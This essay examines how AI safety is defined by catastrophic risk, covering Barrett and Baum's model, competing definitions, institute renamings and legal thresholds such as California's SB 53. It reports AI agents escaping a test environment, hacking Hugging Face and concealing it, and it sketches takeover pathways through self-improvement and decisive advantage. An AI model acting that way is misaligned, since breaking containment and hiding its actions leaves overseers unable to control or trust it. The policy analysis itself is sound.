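# Defining AI safety by catastrophic risk and dividing it into sub-problems

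## What it means to define AI safety by catastrophe

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. People in the field disagree about how much harm, and what kinds, the term should cover. Some include everything from a biased diagnostic tool to human extinction. Others reserve the term, wholly or mainly, for work that lowers the risk of a global catastrophe. The clearest definition of this narrower kind comes from *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) by Barrett and Baum, risk analysts at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. They define safety as "any measure applied in any way to an AI system" that makes the AI less likely to cause "a major global catastrophe", and they include three groups of measures.

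Some measures stop people from launching a dangerous system, as when a review board turns down a risky research project. Others stop a system from gaining so much power that nobody could resist it, for instance by limiting how far it can improve itself. The rest give the system goals that would keep it from causing a catastrophe even if it had that power.

A small firm worried about embezzlement has much the same options. It can do without a bookkeeper. It can hire one and require a second signature on every payment, so that even a crook could not empty the account. Or it can hire someone so honest that full access to the account does no harm. (A nervous owner would look for an honest bookkeeper and still insist on the second signature.)

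### The scenario behind the definition

Barrett and Baum had a particular scenario in mind, and describing it takes much of the field's vocabulary. People build a *seed AI*, an AI that can start repeatedly improving its own software or hardware. It makes a better AI, which makes a better one still, in a process called *takeoff*. The takeoff produces a *superintelligence*, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The superintelligence gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

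Each group of measures interrupts the chain of events leading to catastrophe at a different point. Preventing the launch of a seed AI prevents takeoff. Limiting takeoff is a form of *containment*, which means restricting an AI's effect on the world so that it does not gain the decisive advantage. Measures that work on the AI's goals, called *goal safety*, have to prevent the catastrophe if everything earlier has failed. These groups follow the branches of a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events and conditions that lead to a failure, which is why defining AI safety by catastrophe also divides it into sub-problems.

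Researchers disagreed in 2016 about whether any of this could happen. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes a continuing debate about whether superintelligence is possible and whether anyone could control it.

The definition depends on the word "catastrophe", which Barrett and Baum deliberately left undefined. They saw its meaning as a difficult moral question, involving the value of distant future generations, and their model works whatever the answer. Other writers use two distinct terms. A *global catastrophe* is worldwide harm, up to and including human extinction, though definitions differ on how severe the harm must be. An *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered.

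The two authors assume that a superintelligence with decisive power over humanity is not a catastrophe unless it does something terrible with that power. They call this position contestable and adopt it only as a starting point. Many people would disagree. Someone who thinks that permanently losing control of the future itself curtails humanity's potential would count even a benevolent machine ruler as an existential catastrophe. On that view, good goals would not be enough unless they led the AI to hand the power back.

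### Borrowing the wording

Taken literally, the definition has some odd results, which matter to anyone who means to copy it into a grant call or a bill.

A measure counts as safety if it *reduces* the risk, whatever the people behind it intended, so you can't tell whether it belongs from its type alone. Barrett and Baum come close to admitting this in a footnote. They describe keeping an AI disconnected from the outside world as a form of containment, but note that it need not increase safety, since some researchers argue that a connected AI would be safer under certain circumstances. Funders have to decide what to support long before anyone knows its effect, and working definitions tend to refer to prospects or aims instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* cover technical research that *could*, if it succeeds, help reduce existential risk from AI to extremely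 low levels. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a much broader definition in *What Is AI Safety?*, covering any research project whose *aim* is to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

The phrase about measures "applied" to an AI system is also awkward. The paper's glossary defines an AI system as software plus the hardware it runs on, but the paper's own list of ways to reduce the risk includes review boards, money for safety research, and enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up with a takeoff. These all act on people, so the definition covers them only if "in any way" is read very broadly. Elsewhere the paper uses a plainer definition, in which safety means reducing the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence. That version would better suit a drafter who wants the definition to include laws and treaties.

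Defining AI safety by catastrophe can exclude measures that prevent smaller harms. In the summer of 2026, according to Rough, AI agents based on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal it. A measure that would have stopped them clearly counts as AI safety under a definition that covers all harms. Under the catastrophe-based definition, it counts only if it also lowers the risk of a global disaster. It probably does, since an AI escaping a test environment is a small case of failed containment. But someone has to make that argument, and it is much harder to make for a measure against biased medical software.

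### Neighbouring terms

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) gives "AI safety", "alignment" and "existential safety" separate meanings. Many people use the terms almost interchangeably, which Critch calls a mistake, at least for anyone guiding technical work.

| Term | Meaning, after Critch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Getting AI systems to avoid risks, large or small | A self-driving car that avoids collisions |
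| AI existential safety | Keeping AI from posing risks to humanity at least as grave, morally, as extinction | Work to prevent AI from wiping out humanity |
| AI alignment | Getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants | An assistant that does what its user meant |
| AI governance | Identifying norms for AI developers and AI systems, and enforcing them | A law on how companies may use personal data |
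| AI ethics | Principles that developers and systems should follow, and the debate over them | An argument about what makes an algorithm fair |

Barrett and Baum's sense of "safety" belongs in the second row, or slightly above it, since a global catastrophe need not be as bad as extinction. Critch advises against calling existential safety simply "safety" because the usage will not last as the field grows, because existential safety deserves attention that nobody confuses with concern for the safety of cars, and because people can form alliances around safety in the ordinary sense.

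The line between alignment and existential safety is more contentious. Most alignment work concerns one person and one system, and Critch thinks that solving that problem would leave much of the danger in place. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that alignment reduces the danger directly, because giving developers better control over what their systems are trying to do lowers the risk of very competent AI doing things that no one wants. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful agent does not automatically make a society better able to survive, and he attributed the largest share of the existential risk to causes other than individual systems with the wrong objectives.

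This is a disagreement about the sizes of risks. Terminology can't settle it but can still affect which research gets funded. Critch gave research areas "entirely subjective" scores for their helpfulness to existential safety. Preference learning, a standard alignment topic, got 1 out of 10. Fairness in machine learning got 6 and accountability got 8, though most people would classify both as ethics. A programme for "alignment" could therefore have very different grantees from a programme for "existential safety".

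In practice, people use "AI safety" more loosely than any of these definitions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to work on existential risk by thinkers such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then to a 2016 research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That agenda translated the concern into five technical problems, such as harmful side effects and systems that game their reward, which can arise at any scale. Most later work has also been technical. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found only 28 papers on catastrophic risk among 2,182 papers on AI safety, or 1.3%. That figure probably understates the connection, because a paper on how attackers get past a model's safeguards may help prevent a catastrophe without mentioning one. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of safety papers with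 that of ethics papers and found words for catastrophic risk only on the safety side. The topic therefore distinguishes safety research from ethics research, although few safety papers are about it. Some safety work leaves it out entirely. *Astra* (2026), an Indian classification of AI safety risks into 37 classes, excludes existential and catastrophic risks as too speculative for India at present.

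### Who draws the boundary

A funder's definition of AI safety affects which researchers it funds. A Future of Life Institute fellowship covers tuition and fees for five years and, at universities in the US, UK and Canada, provides $40,000 a year for living expenses. (The institute has paused the programme and is not taking applications in the fall of 2026.) Work on preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles does not automatically qualify, nor does work on preventing racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending. The institute calls such work valuable but outside the fellowship's scope, unless the applicant has a coherent plan for applying it to existential risk. In practice, eligibility therefore depends more on the research plan than on the topic.

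Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Under some definitions, the new name would mean a change of subject. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for example, confines safety to *unintended* harm, so a terrorist's use of AI would be a security matter. But according to Rough, the British government had already interpreted AI safety as covering both accidental and deliberate harm. The institute now describes its goal as ensuring that advanced AI is "safe, secure and beneficial", a remit too broad to help staff decide whether to spend the next year on engineered viruses or on biased hiring software.

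Legislators have the least room for error. The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* explains that the definitions in a statute fix the scope of the law and the powers of the agency that enforces it. Courts in many jurisdictions also give legal terms their ordinary meaning, even when experts use them differently. If a statute used "AI safety" to mean the prevention of extinction, a judge might therefore read it to include the safety of cars. Bad terms are also hard to replace. In the 1990s the US restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and initially set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

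*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee says that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, must decide which risks society accepts. This leaves open which researchers it should consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field affect whom the public and politicians regard as its experts. A committee that understands AI safety as preventing extinction will tend to call witnesses on superintelligence, and may never hear from people who study surveillance or discrimination.

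### The choices a definition has to make

Anyone who drafts or judges a catastrophe-based definition has five questions to answer. The order matters, because each answer narrows the next.

1. *Which harms count?* The definition can admit catastrophes only, give them priority, or treat them as one kind of harm among many. It also has to say whether harm that people do with AI counts alongside harm that an AI does by itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that starts from catastrophic outcomes and arrives at cyberattacks and at chemical and biological weapons, with human users of the AI in view. The scenario of Barrett and Baum needs no human attacker.

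2. *How severe must the harm be?* The line can lie at extinction, at a permanent loss of humanity's potential, or at some number of deaths or amount of damage. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, chose extinction because it is relatively concrete and because most people agree that it matters.

3. *How should the problem be divided?* Launch, decisive advantage and goals are one way to split it. Whatever the split, its key words need a meaning. "Launch" could refer to public release alone, or also to training, testing and use inside the company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, so a rule that applied only at public release would not have covered them.

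4. *Does the division hold up?* The parts may leave something out, or one measure may belong to two of them. A single cause might also defeat several safeguards together.

5. *How should the division guide priorities?* A list of sub-problems does not rank them. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the branches of their model, because too many of the values were highly uncertain, and so their three groups come with no indication of which deserves the next pound or dollar.

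## Choosing which harms the field should cover

Anyone defining AI safety must first decide which harms to cover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions: one based on catastrophe, one that covers all harms (their own proposal, which they call the Safety Conception), and one based on method. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners look for ways an engineered system could hurt someone, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend changes that reduce the total risk. Under this definition, research belongs to the field if it applies those methods to AI.

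The three definitions disagree about quite ordinary projects:

| Research project | Catastrophes only | All harms | Engineering methods only |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument that capable AI agents would tend to seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| A plan to license models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Yes, if it targets catastrophes | Yes | No |
| A detector for inputs that a medical AI was not built to handle | Only with an argument linking it to catastrophe | Yes | Yes |
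| A study of how hiring software disadvantages women | No | Yes | Only if it uses something like hazard analysis |
| A design for new forms of political representation using AI | No | No | No |

The last row shows that the all-harms definition excludes some work, although critics often complain that it lets in everything. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out most work on whether the people who wield AI do so legitimately, on justice for those whom AI has already harmed, and on using AI to make life better.

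### The argument for all harms

Harding and Kirk-Giannini practise what philosophers call conceptual engineering. They are more interested in which meaning of a term would be most useful than in what people now mean by it. They think many researchers would agree that AI safety is about preventing harm from AI, but in practice treat bias, privacy and misinformation as subjects for other fields.

They judge a concept of AI safety by whether it explains what unites the field's standard research programmes and whether it helps to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

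The test of unity is hard to pass because the field's work is so varied. A philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power and an engineer who builds a detector for abnormal inputs share no methods and little vocabulary, but on this account they share the aim of preventing harm. Preventing catastrophe can't unify the field in the same way, because most of its technical research consists of experiments on existing models and has no deep connection with disasters. A language model can both write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because of what was in its training text, and separating the two harms hides this common cause. Defining the field by engineering methods would exclude the philosopher's work, while a definition broader than preventing all harms would bring in projects that have no common aim.

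This objection works well against a definition based on a project's subject. It has less force against Barrett and Baum, who count any measure that lowers the risk of catastrophe, whatever its subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on today's models then qualifies only with the extra premise that its lessons will carry over to later and more powerful systems. Two teams could run the same experiments, and only the team that already believes in catastrophic risk would write a paragraph arguing that the results apply to future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping, but a funder might consider it due diligence, since the Future of Life Institute asks its applicants for much the same paragraph. Which description is right probably depends on whether anyone reads the paragraph critically.

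Their practical test compares three imagined research communities. In the Safe Scenario, researchers rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and politicians consult experts based on their knowledge of how to prevent harm. In the Catastrophic Scenario, researchers and politicians use the same criteria but count only catastrophic harm from future systems. In the Engineering Scenario, all harm counts again, but projects must use recognisable engineering methods and the experts must be engineers.

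Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the Safe Scenario to prevent the most harm, because good projects would be discarded under the other two without being compared with others. They give three further reasons. Technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that exist. People with broader knowledge of how technology and society interact may have ideas that also help against catastrophes. A company could use a catastrophe-only definition to talk about safety while resisting regulation of the harm its products do now.

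To those worried about extinction, who will object that work on catastrophes would lose priority in a broader field, Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than the alternatives, it still ranks first under the Safe Scenario. They suspect that it doesn't, in which case the field was wrong to favour it. They would like research on catastrophes and research on other harms to appear at the same conferences, AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to consider proposals that never mention catastrophe.

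### Would a broad field rank its work by expected harm?

This argument has a gap because the all-harms definition determines which projects belong to the field but not how to rank them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate the ranking when they describe the Safe Scenario. A real field with the same boundaries might rank its projects by expected harm, or by what journal editors like, what companies will pay for, or what was in the news.

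Stipulating the ranking almost guarantees that the Safe Scenario comes out ahead, because choosing the best projects from a full list can't prevent less total harm than choosing the best from half of it. The same reasoning would also imply that no charity should ever specialise.

Real committees have to guess how much good a project will do, and their guesses can be systematically wrong. Suppose project A will certainly spare 1,000 people a serious harm, while project B has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would strike a billion people. B's expected benefit is 10,000 people spared, ten times A's, so a perfect ranker would fund B. A committee that marks B down by a factor of 20 because it can't measure B's effect would estimate its benefit at 500 people and fund A. A committee allowed to consider only catastrophes would correctly fund B without having to compare the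 two.

If B's real chance is one in 10 million, its expected benefit falls to 100 people, A is the better project, and the catastrophe-only committee wastes its money. The choice of scope therefore depends partly on which way we expect the people applying it to err.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give a reason to expect funding committees to err in favour of present harms, though they don't draw this conclusion. If work on existing systems is easier to assess, committees will be more confident of its benefits, and cautious committees fund work they are confident in. But the narrow community is just as idealised as the broad one. In practice it might fund whoever shares its outlook, which is the same problem the gatekeeping complaint raises.

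A drafter could drop the word "future" from the definition. The Catastrophic Scenario restricts the field to both severe harms and systems that don't exist yet, and several of the objections to it apply only to the second restriction. Alternatively, the drafter could define the field broadly and either write down the ranking rule separately or reserve part of the budget for catastrophes. Much less would then depend on the definition.

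### What a narrower scope offers

Yudkowsky wants separate names for keeping AIs from killing everyone and for getting banks' AIs to make fair loans. He told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. The methods do differ, because an auditor of lending software can count thousands of past decisions, while people who study extinction have no comparable data. They must rely on theory, small-scale tests and models of how a disaster might unfold, and they can't correct their mistakes after the event. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the tools overlap more than the measurements do, since techniques for seeing inside a model are useful to both groups.

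*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) starts from conventional system safety, which deals with physical harm to people, property and the environment. It would add psychological harm, partly because of what regulators learned from social media. It would exclude systemic harms, which AI causes by reinforcing patterns already present in society, because they pose practical problems that current safety methods can't solve. This limit is sensible for a regulator who must certify products next year. But a research field defined this way would leave out any problem that nobody yet knows how to handle, including superintelligence.

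In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) provide numbers that help test the claim that a broad field neglects rare, extreme harms. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for research on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", ending the search on 1 November 2023. They also followed citations outward from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that perform badly because some training examples are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents tampering with their own reward signal, and included the papers that discuss existential risk directly.

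Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take this as evidence that the field is much wider than its reputation suggests. They argue that presenting it as a campaign against extinction may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who don't believe predictions of extinction. Someone who favours a narrow scope can read the same counts as a failing, because the field gave the worst outcomes the least attention.

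The sample isn't enough to decide which reading is better. A search for "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary statistics. The review excludes most preprints and all online forums, where much of the work on extinction appears. Some research relevant to catastrophe, including work on agents whose goals differ from what people want, is also counted in other groups. The counts show that peer-reviewed AI safety research up to late 2023 was largely about reliability, but they give little indication of how much work on catastrophe existed elsewhere.

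The most practical advantage of a narrow scope is a clear mandate. Albergotti compares AI safety with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, and asks what would happen if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. No agency could do all that. But this argument applies to individual agencies, and a broad field can contain institutions with narrow mandates, and probably should. Medicine, for example, covers everything from acne to Ebola without requiring any one clinic to treat both.

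It is also uncertain whether a mandate confined to extinction would attract much public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. (They work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have a practical interest in the answer.)

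A catastrophe-based definition can also be hard to keep narrow. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI systems can worsen other existential risks through their social and political effects. If so, work on those harms falls within the definition. The paper proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how likely they are, and a funder would need those estimates. Almost any harm can contribute a little to an eventual catastrophe, so a definition that accepts every such contribution covers almost all harms.

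### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why we shouldn't care about both. Critics of the focus on doomsday answer that money, talent and attention are limited, so whatever goes to speculative disasters is lost to people AI is hurting now, many of them in communities that were already badly off.

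*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes critics' claims one by one, including the claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment in AI. For such talk to reduce work on current harms in this way, it must first increase hype and investment, and that increase must then lead people to do less about those harms. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase, and it could have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction.

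Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the claim that concerns public opinion. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split evenly between the US and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. Everyone then rated possible outcomes of AI.

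The table shows how much the existential headlines moved the average rating, compared with the control group.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | n/a | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | n/a | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | n/a | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
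| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | n/a | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The judgements of significance allow for the number of hypotheses tested. People who read about extinction came to think AI was more capable of causing it, but they did not consistently worry less about anything else. The only result that supports the critics, the fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it.

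So the claim that frightening people about extinction distracts them from bias looks wrong. But the experiments don't test whether institutions get distracted. Five headlines in one survey are little exposure compared with years of coverage. More importantly, a participant can report more worry about everything at once, whereas a ministry that hires a specialist in engineered viruses has one post fewer for a specialist in discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

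They also found that participants, reasonably, thought AI less likely to cause existential harms than immediate ones. But participants rated the two about equally when asked how large the impact would be *if* the outcomes occurred. A ten-point scale may not be able to distinguish between very large impacts. Still, if a broad field based its priorities on ratings like these, the number of lives at stake would hardly affect those priorities, which is far from the Safe Scenario.

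### Two communities that seldom write together

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who study social harms to work more closely with those who study catastrophic harms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how rarely the two groups work together now. They used keywords, then a language model, to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their keywords, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and only 609 about both.

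They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with a single paper. Of the links between the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1% connected people in the same category. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, where each step leads from an author to a co-author. That figure rose to 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" over the same network. The division is therefore real, although the comparison with shuffled labels suggests it is only partial.

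Their claim that the two sides depend on a handful of go-betweens is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics, but the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing papers with very many others. Also, 51% of the authors on the map had keywords from both sides in their published work, though a single stray keyword is enough to count.

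Co-authorship also misses much of the exchange between researchers, who may read and use each other's work for years without writing a paper together. The map doesn't show why the communities are separate, either. They have different conferences, funders and university departments, and a broader definition of AI safety would not change any of these by itself, though it could help if funders acted on it.

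### A perfectly safe AI that does nothing

Some of the people most worried about extinction dislike the word "safety", whichever harms it covers, because they see safety as only a proxy for their goal, which is for the long-term future to go well. An AI that does nothing is safe, but it doesn't help achieve that goal. These critics think humanity should eventually build superintelligence because so much of the future's value depends on it. They fear that researchers in a field devoted to "safety" will mistake a harmless but useless system for a solution.

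By Yudkowsky's standard, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities, still counts as "safe" when the risk that its use will kill over a billion people is as high as one in two, but no higher. He reasons that anyone who can get the risk that low, with a system powerful enough to end the danger from other AI projects, has solved most of the problem and could soon get it much lower. This threshold is so far from the everyday meaning of "safe" that legislation should use a different word for it.

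The objection applies to both kinds of definition, but somewhat more to the all-harms kind, because a definition that covers more harms gives more grounds for faulting a useful system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also deliberately leave the benefits to other fields. But "a good long-term future" would be a poor replacement in a statute, since people disagree about what a good future is. A modest solution is to use "safety" for not killing everyone and something like "safe and beneficial AI" for the whole project.

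Safety engineers have an older way of dealing with the problem. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) explains that they usually call a system safe if it poses no *unacceptable* risk of harm. What people accept varies by industry and involves a value judgement, so the definition leaves room to weigh risks against benefits.

### How the word stretched

Fearnley and Habli use that engineering definition as a baseline for measuring how the meaning of "safety" has changed. They borrow the term *concept creep* from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed in 2016 that the meanings of words for harm tend to widen over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. Its meaning spread *vertically* to milder cases, such as unrepeated or unintended acts, and *horizontally* to new kinds of cases, such as bullying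 between adults at work or through online messages.

According to Fearnley and Habli, the concept of safety in AI has expanded in two ways. The baseline concept covers harm to property, the environment and human health, where harm to health means death, injury or severe psychological damage. Vertical creep, which extends the concept to less severe harms, has added low mood and emotional dependence on chatbots. Horizontal creep, which extends it to new kinds of harm, has added existential risk and systemic injustice, such as biased software that entrenches discrimination.

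That last item upsets a familiar quarrel. Albergotti reports that for most of a decade "AI safety" was the private vocabulary of a small group concerned with catastrophe, until others stretched it. In the same article Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, says that the term was always broad and that the narrowing is new. If Fearnley and Habli are right, both camps have stretched an older word, and neither can win by appealing to its original meaning. (Their classification of existential risk is debatable. A machine that killed everyone would certainly have harmed human health. What is new is the reliance on systems that don't exist yet, and the concern for humanity's control over its own future.)

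They decline to say whether the creep is good or bad overall. A wider concept encourages developers to consider more of what their systems do to people. It also improves *safety cases*, the structured arguments that builders of nuclear plants and railways use to show that a system is acceptably safe, because whoever writes one has to specify which harms it covers. The drawbacks are overload and vagueness. After the 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Vagueness also makes it easier for a company to pass off a general improvement in its model as an advance in safety.

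The choice of which harms count as AI safety is also political. Yudkowsky told Albergotti he suspected that bias researchers were broadening the term to kill off efforts to prevent extinction. In March 2024, others in the industry worried that if "safety" came to include diversity and content moderation, conservatives would start to see it as "woke AI", and work on bioweapon risks would suffer along with the rest. That prediction is easier to test than Yudkowsky's guess about motives.

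### The renamed institutes

Events in 2025 partly supported this, starting in Britain. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a UK government press release of 14 February 2025, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also quoted Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

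Those two statements are hard to reconcile. Fearnley and Habli quote a 2024 government document that listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the societal harms relevant to safety. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias. Kyle also mentioned that risks might come from the models themselves, not only from people misusing them, so loss of control was still under consideration.

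The American change was more hostile. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. According to Albergotti, the old institute's mandate had ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. The new centre's evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" leaves little obvious room for dangers that nobody has yet observed, and many people would count a takeover by a superintelligence among them.

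Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the American institute's core mission continuing under another name. The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the closer partnership with the Ministry of Defence, while the UK institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that nobody could yet tell which American safety projects would lose out.

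Neither government adopted any of the three definitions that Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare. The British institute's remit includes fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, which are terrible crimes but not global catastrophes. It leaves out bias, which an all-harms definition would include, and it doesn't limit the institute to engineering methods. The remit covers the harms that a security ministry recognises as its business and excludes the rest. Some people had hoped that removing the contested social issues would return "safety" to meaning the prevention of catastrophe, but the governments dropped the word along with those issues.

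President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some of them still write "AI". The order complicates Barrett and Baum's plainer definition of safety, which refers to superintelligence. In a US federal document the word may now mean any AI, so drafters who want the older sense have to define it explicitly.

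## Setting the threshold for a catastrophe

A drafter who gives catastrophes their own field, or a protected share of a budget, still has to say how bad an event must be to count as one. Thresholds in use in late 2026 range from 51 people to all of humanity.

Thresholds differ partly because they serve different purposes. A law that makes companies report disasters needs a number that an official can check within days. A research funder can use a vaguer threshold, since nobody is likely to challenge it in court.

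### Deaths, money and permanence

Scholars of global catastrophe have mostly set the threshold in the millions of deaths. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković counted an event as a global catastrophe if it caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, but not if it caused only 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses. They left the boundary between those figures vague. In a 2016 report with the same title, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set the threshold at the deaths of about a tenth of humanity, or comparable harm. A tenth of humanity is now more than 800 million people. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, well below this threshold.

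A threshold set as a share of humanity rises with population, unlike a fixed number of deaths. Strangely, this means that an event that killed 100 million people would easily have counted as a catastrophe in 1500 but would not count today, even though the death toll would be the same.

Thresholds in money matter mainly for cyberattacks, which seldom kill anyone and can cost a great deal. They also commit the drafter to an exchange rate between lives and property, usually without anyone mentioning it. Bostrom and Ćirković's figures work out at $1 million a death. California's law implies $20 million for each death or serious injury, and OpenAI's own threshold something like $100 million. (I doubt that any of these is a considered view of what a life is worth.)

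The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* uses the test for an existential catastrophe, permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential, rather than a death count. Requiring permanence suits a funder but would be useless in a reporting rule, because nobody can observe it. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is too soon to know whether civilisation will recover.

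### What the laws count

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in September 2025, regulates developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" has to meet all of these conditions:

- At least 51 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the damage and losses to property exceed $1 billion.
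- The harm arises from a single incident.
- The developer's work on the model, or use of it, would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

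The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no probability for either term, so it is unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic would be material.

SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if it involves both severe harm and one of the listed kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these conditions as alternatives, as if any one were enough. A model that merely escaped its developer's control would then pose a catastrophic risk.

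The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) now gives the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act almost the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also has a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

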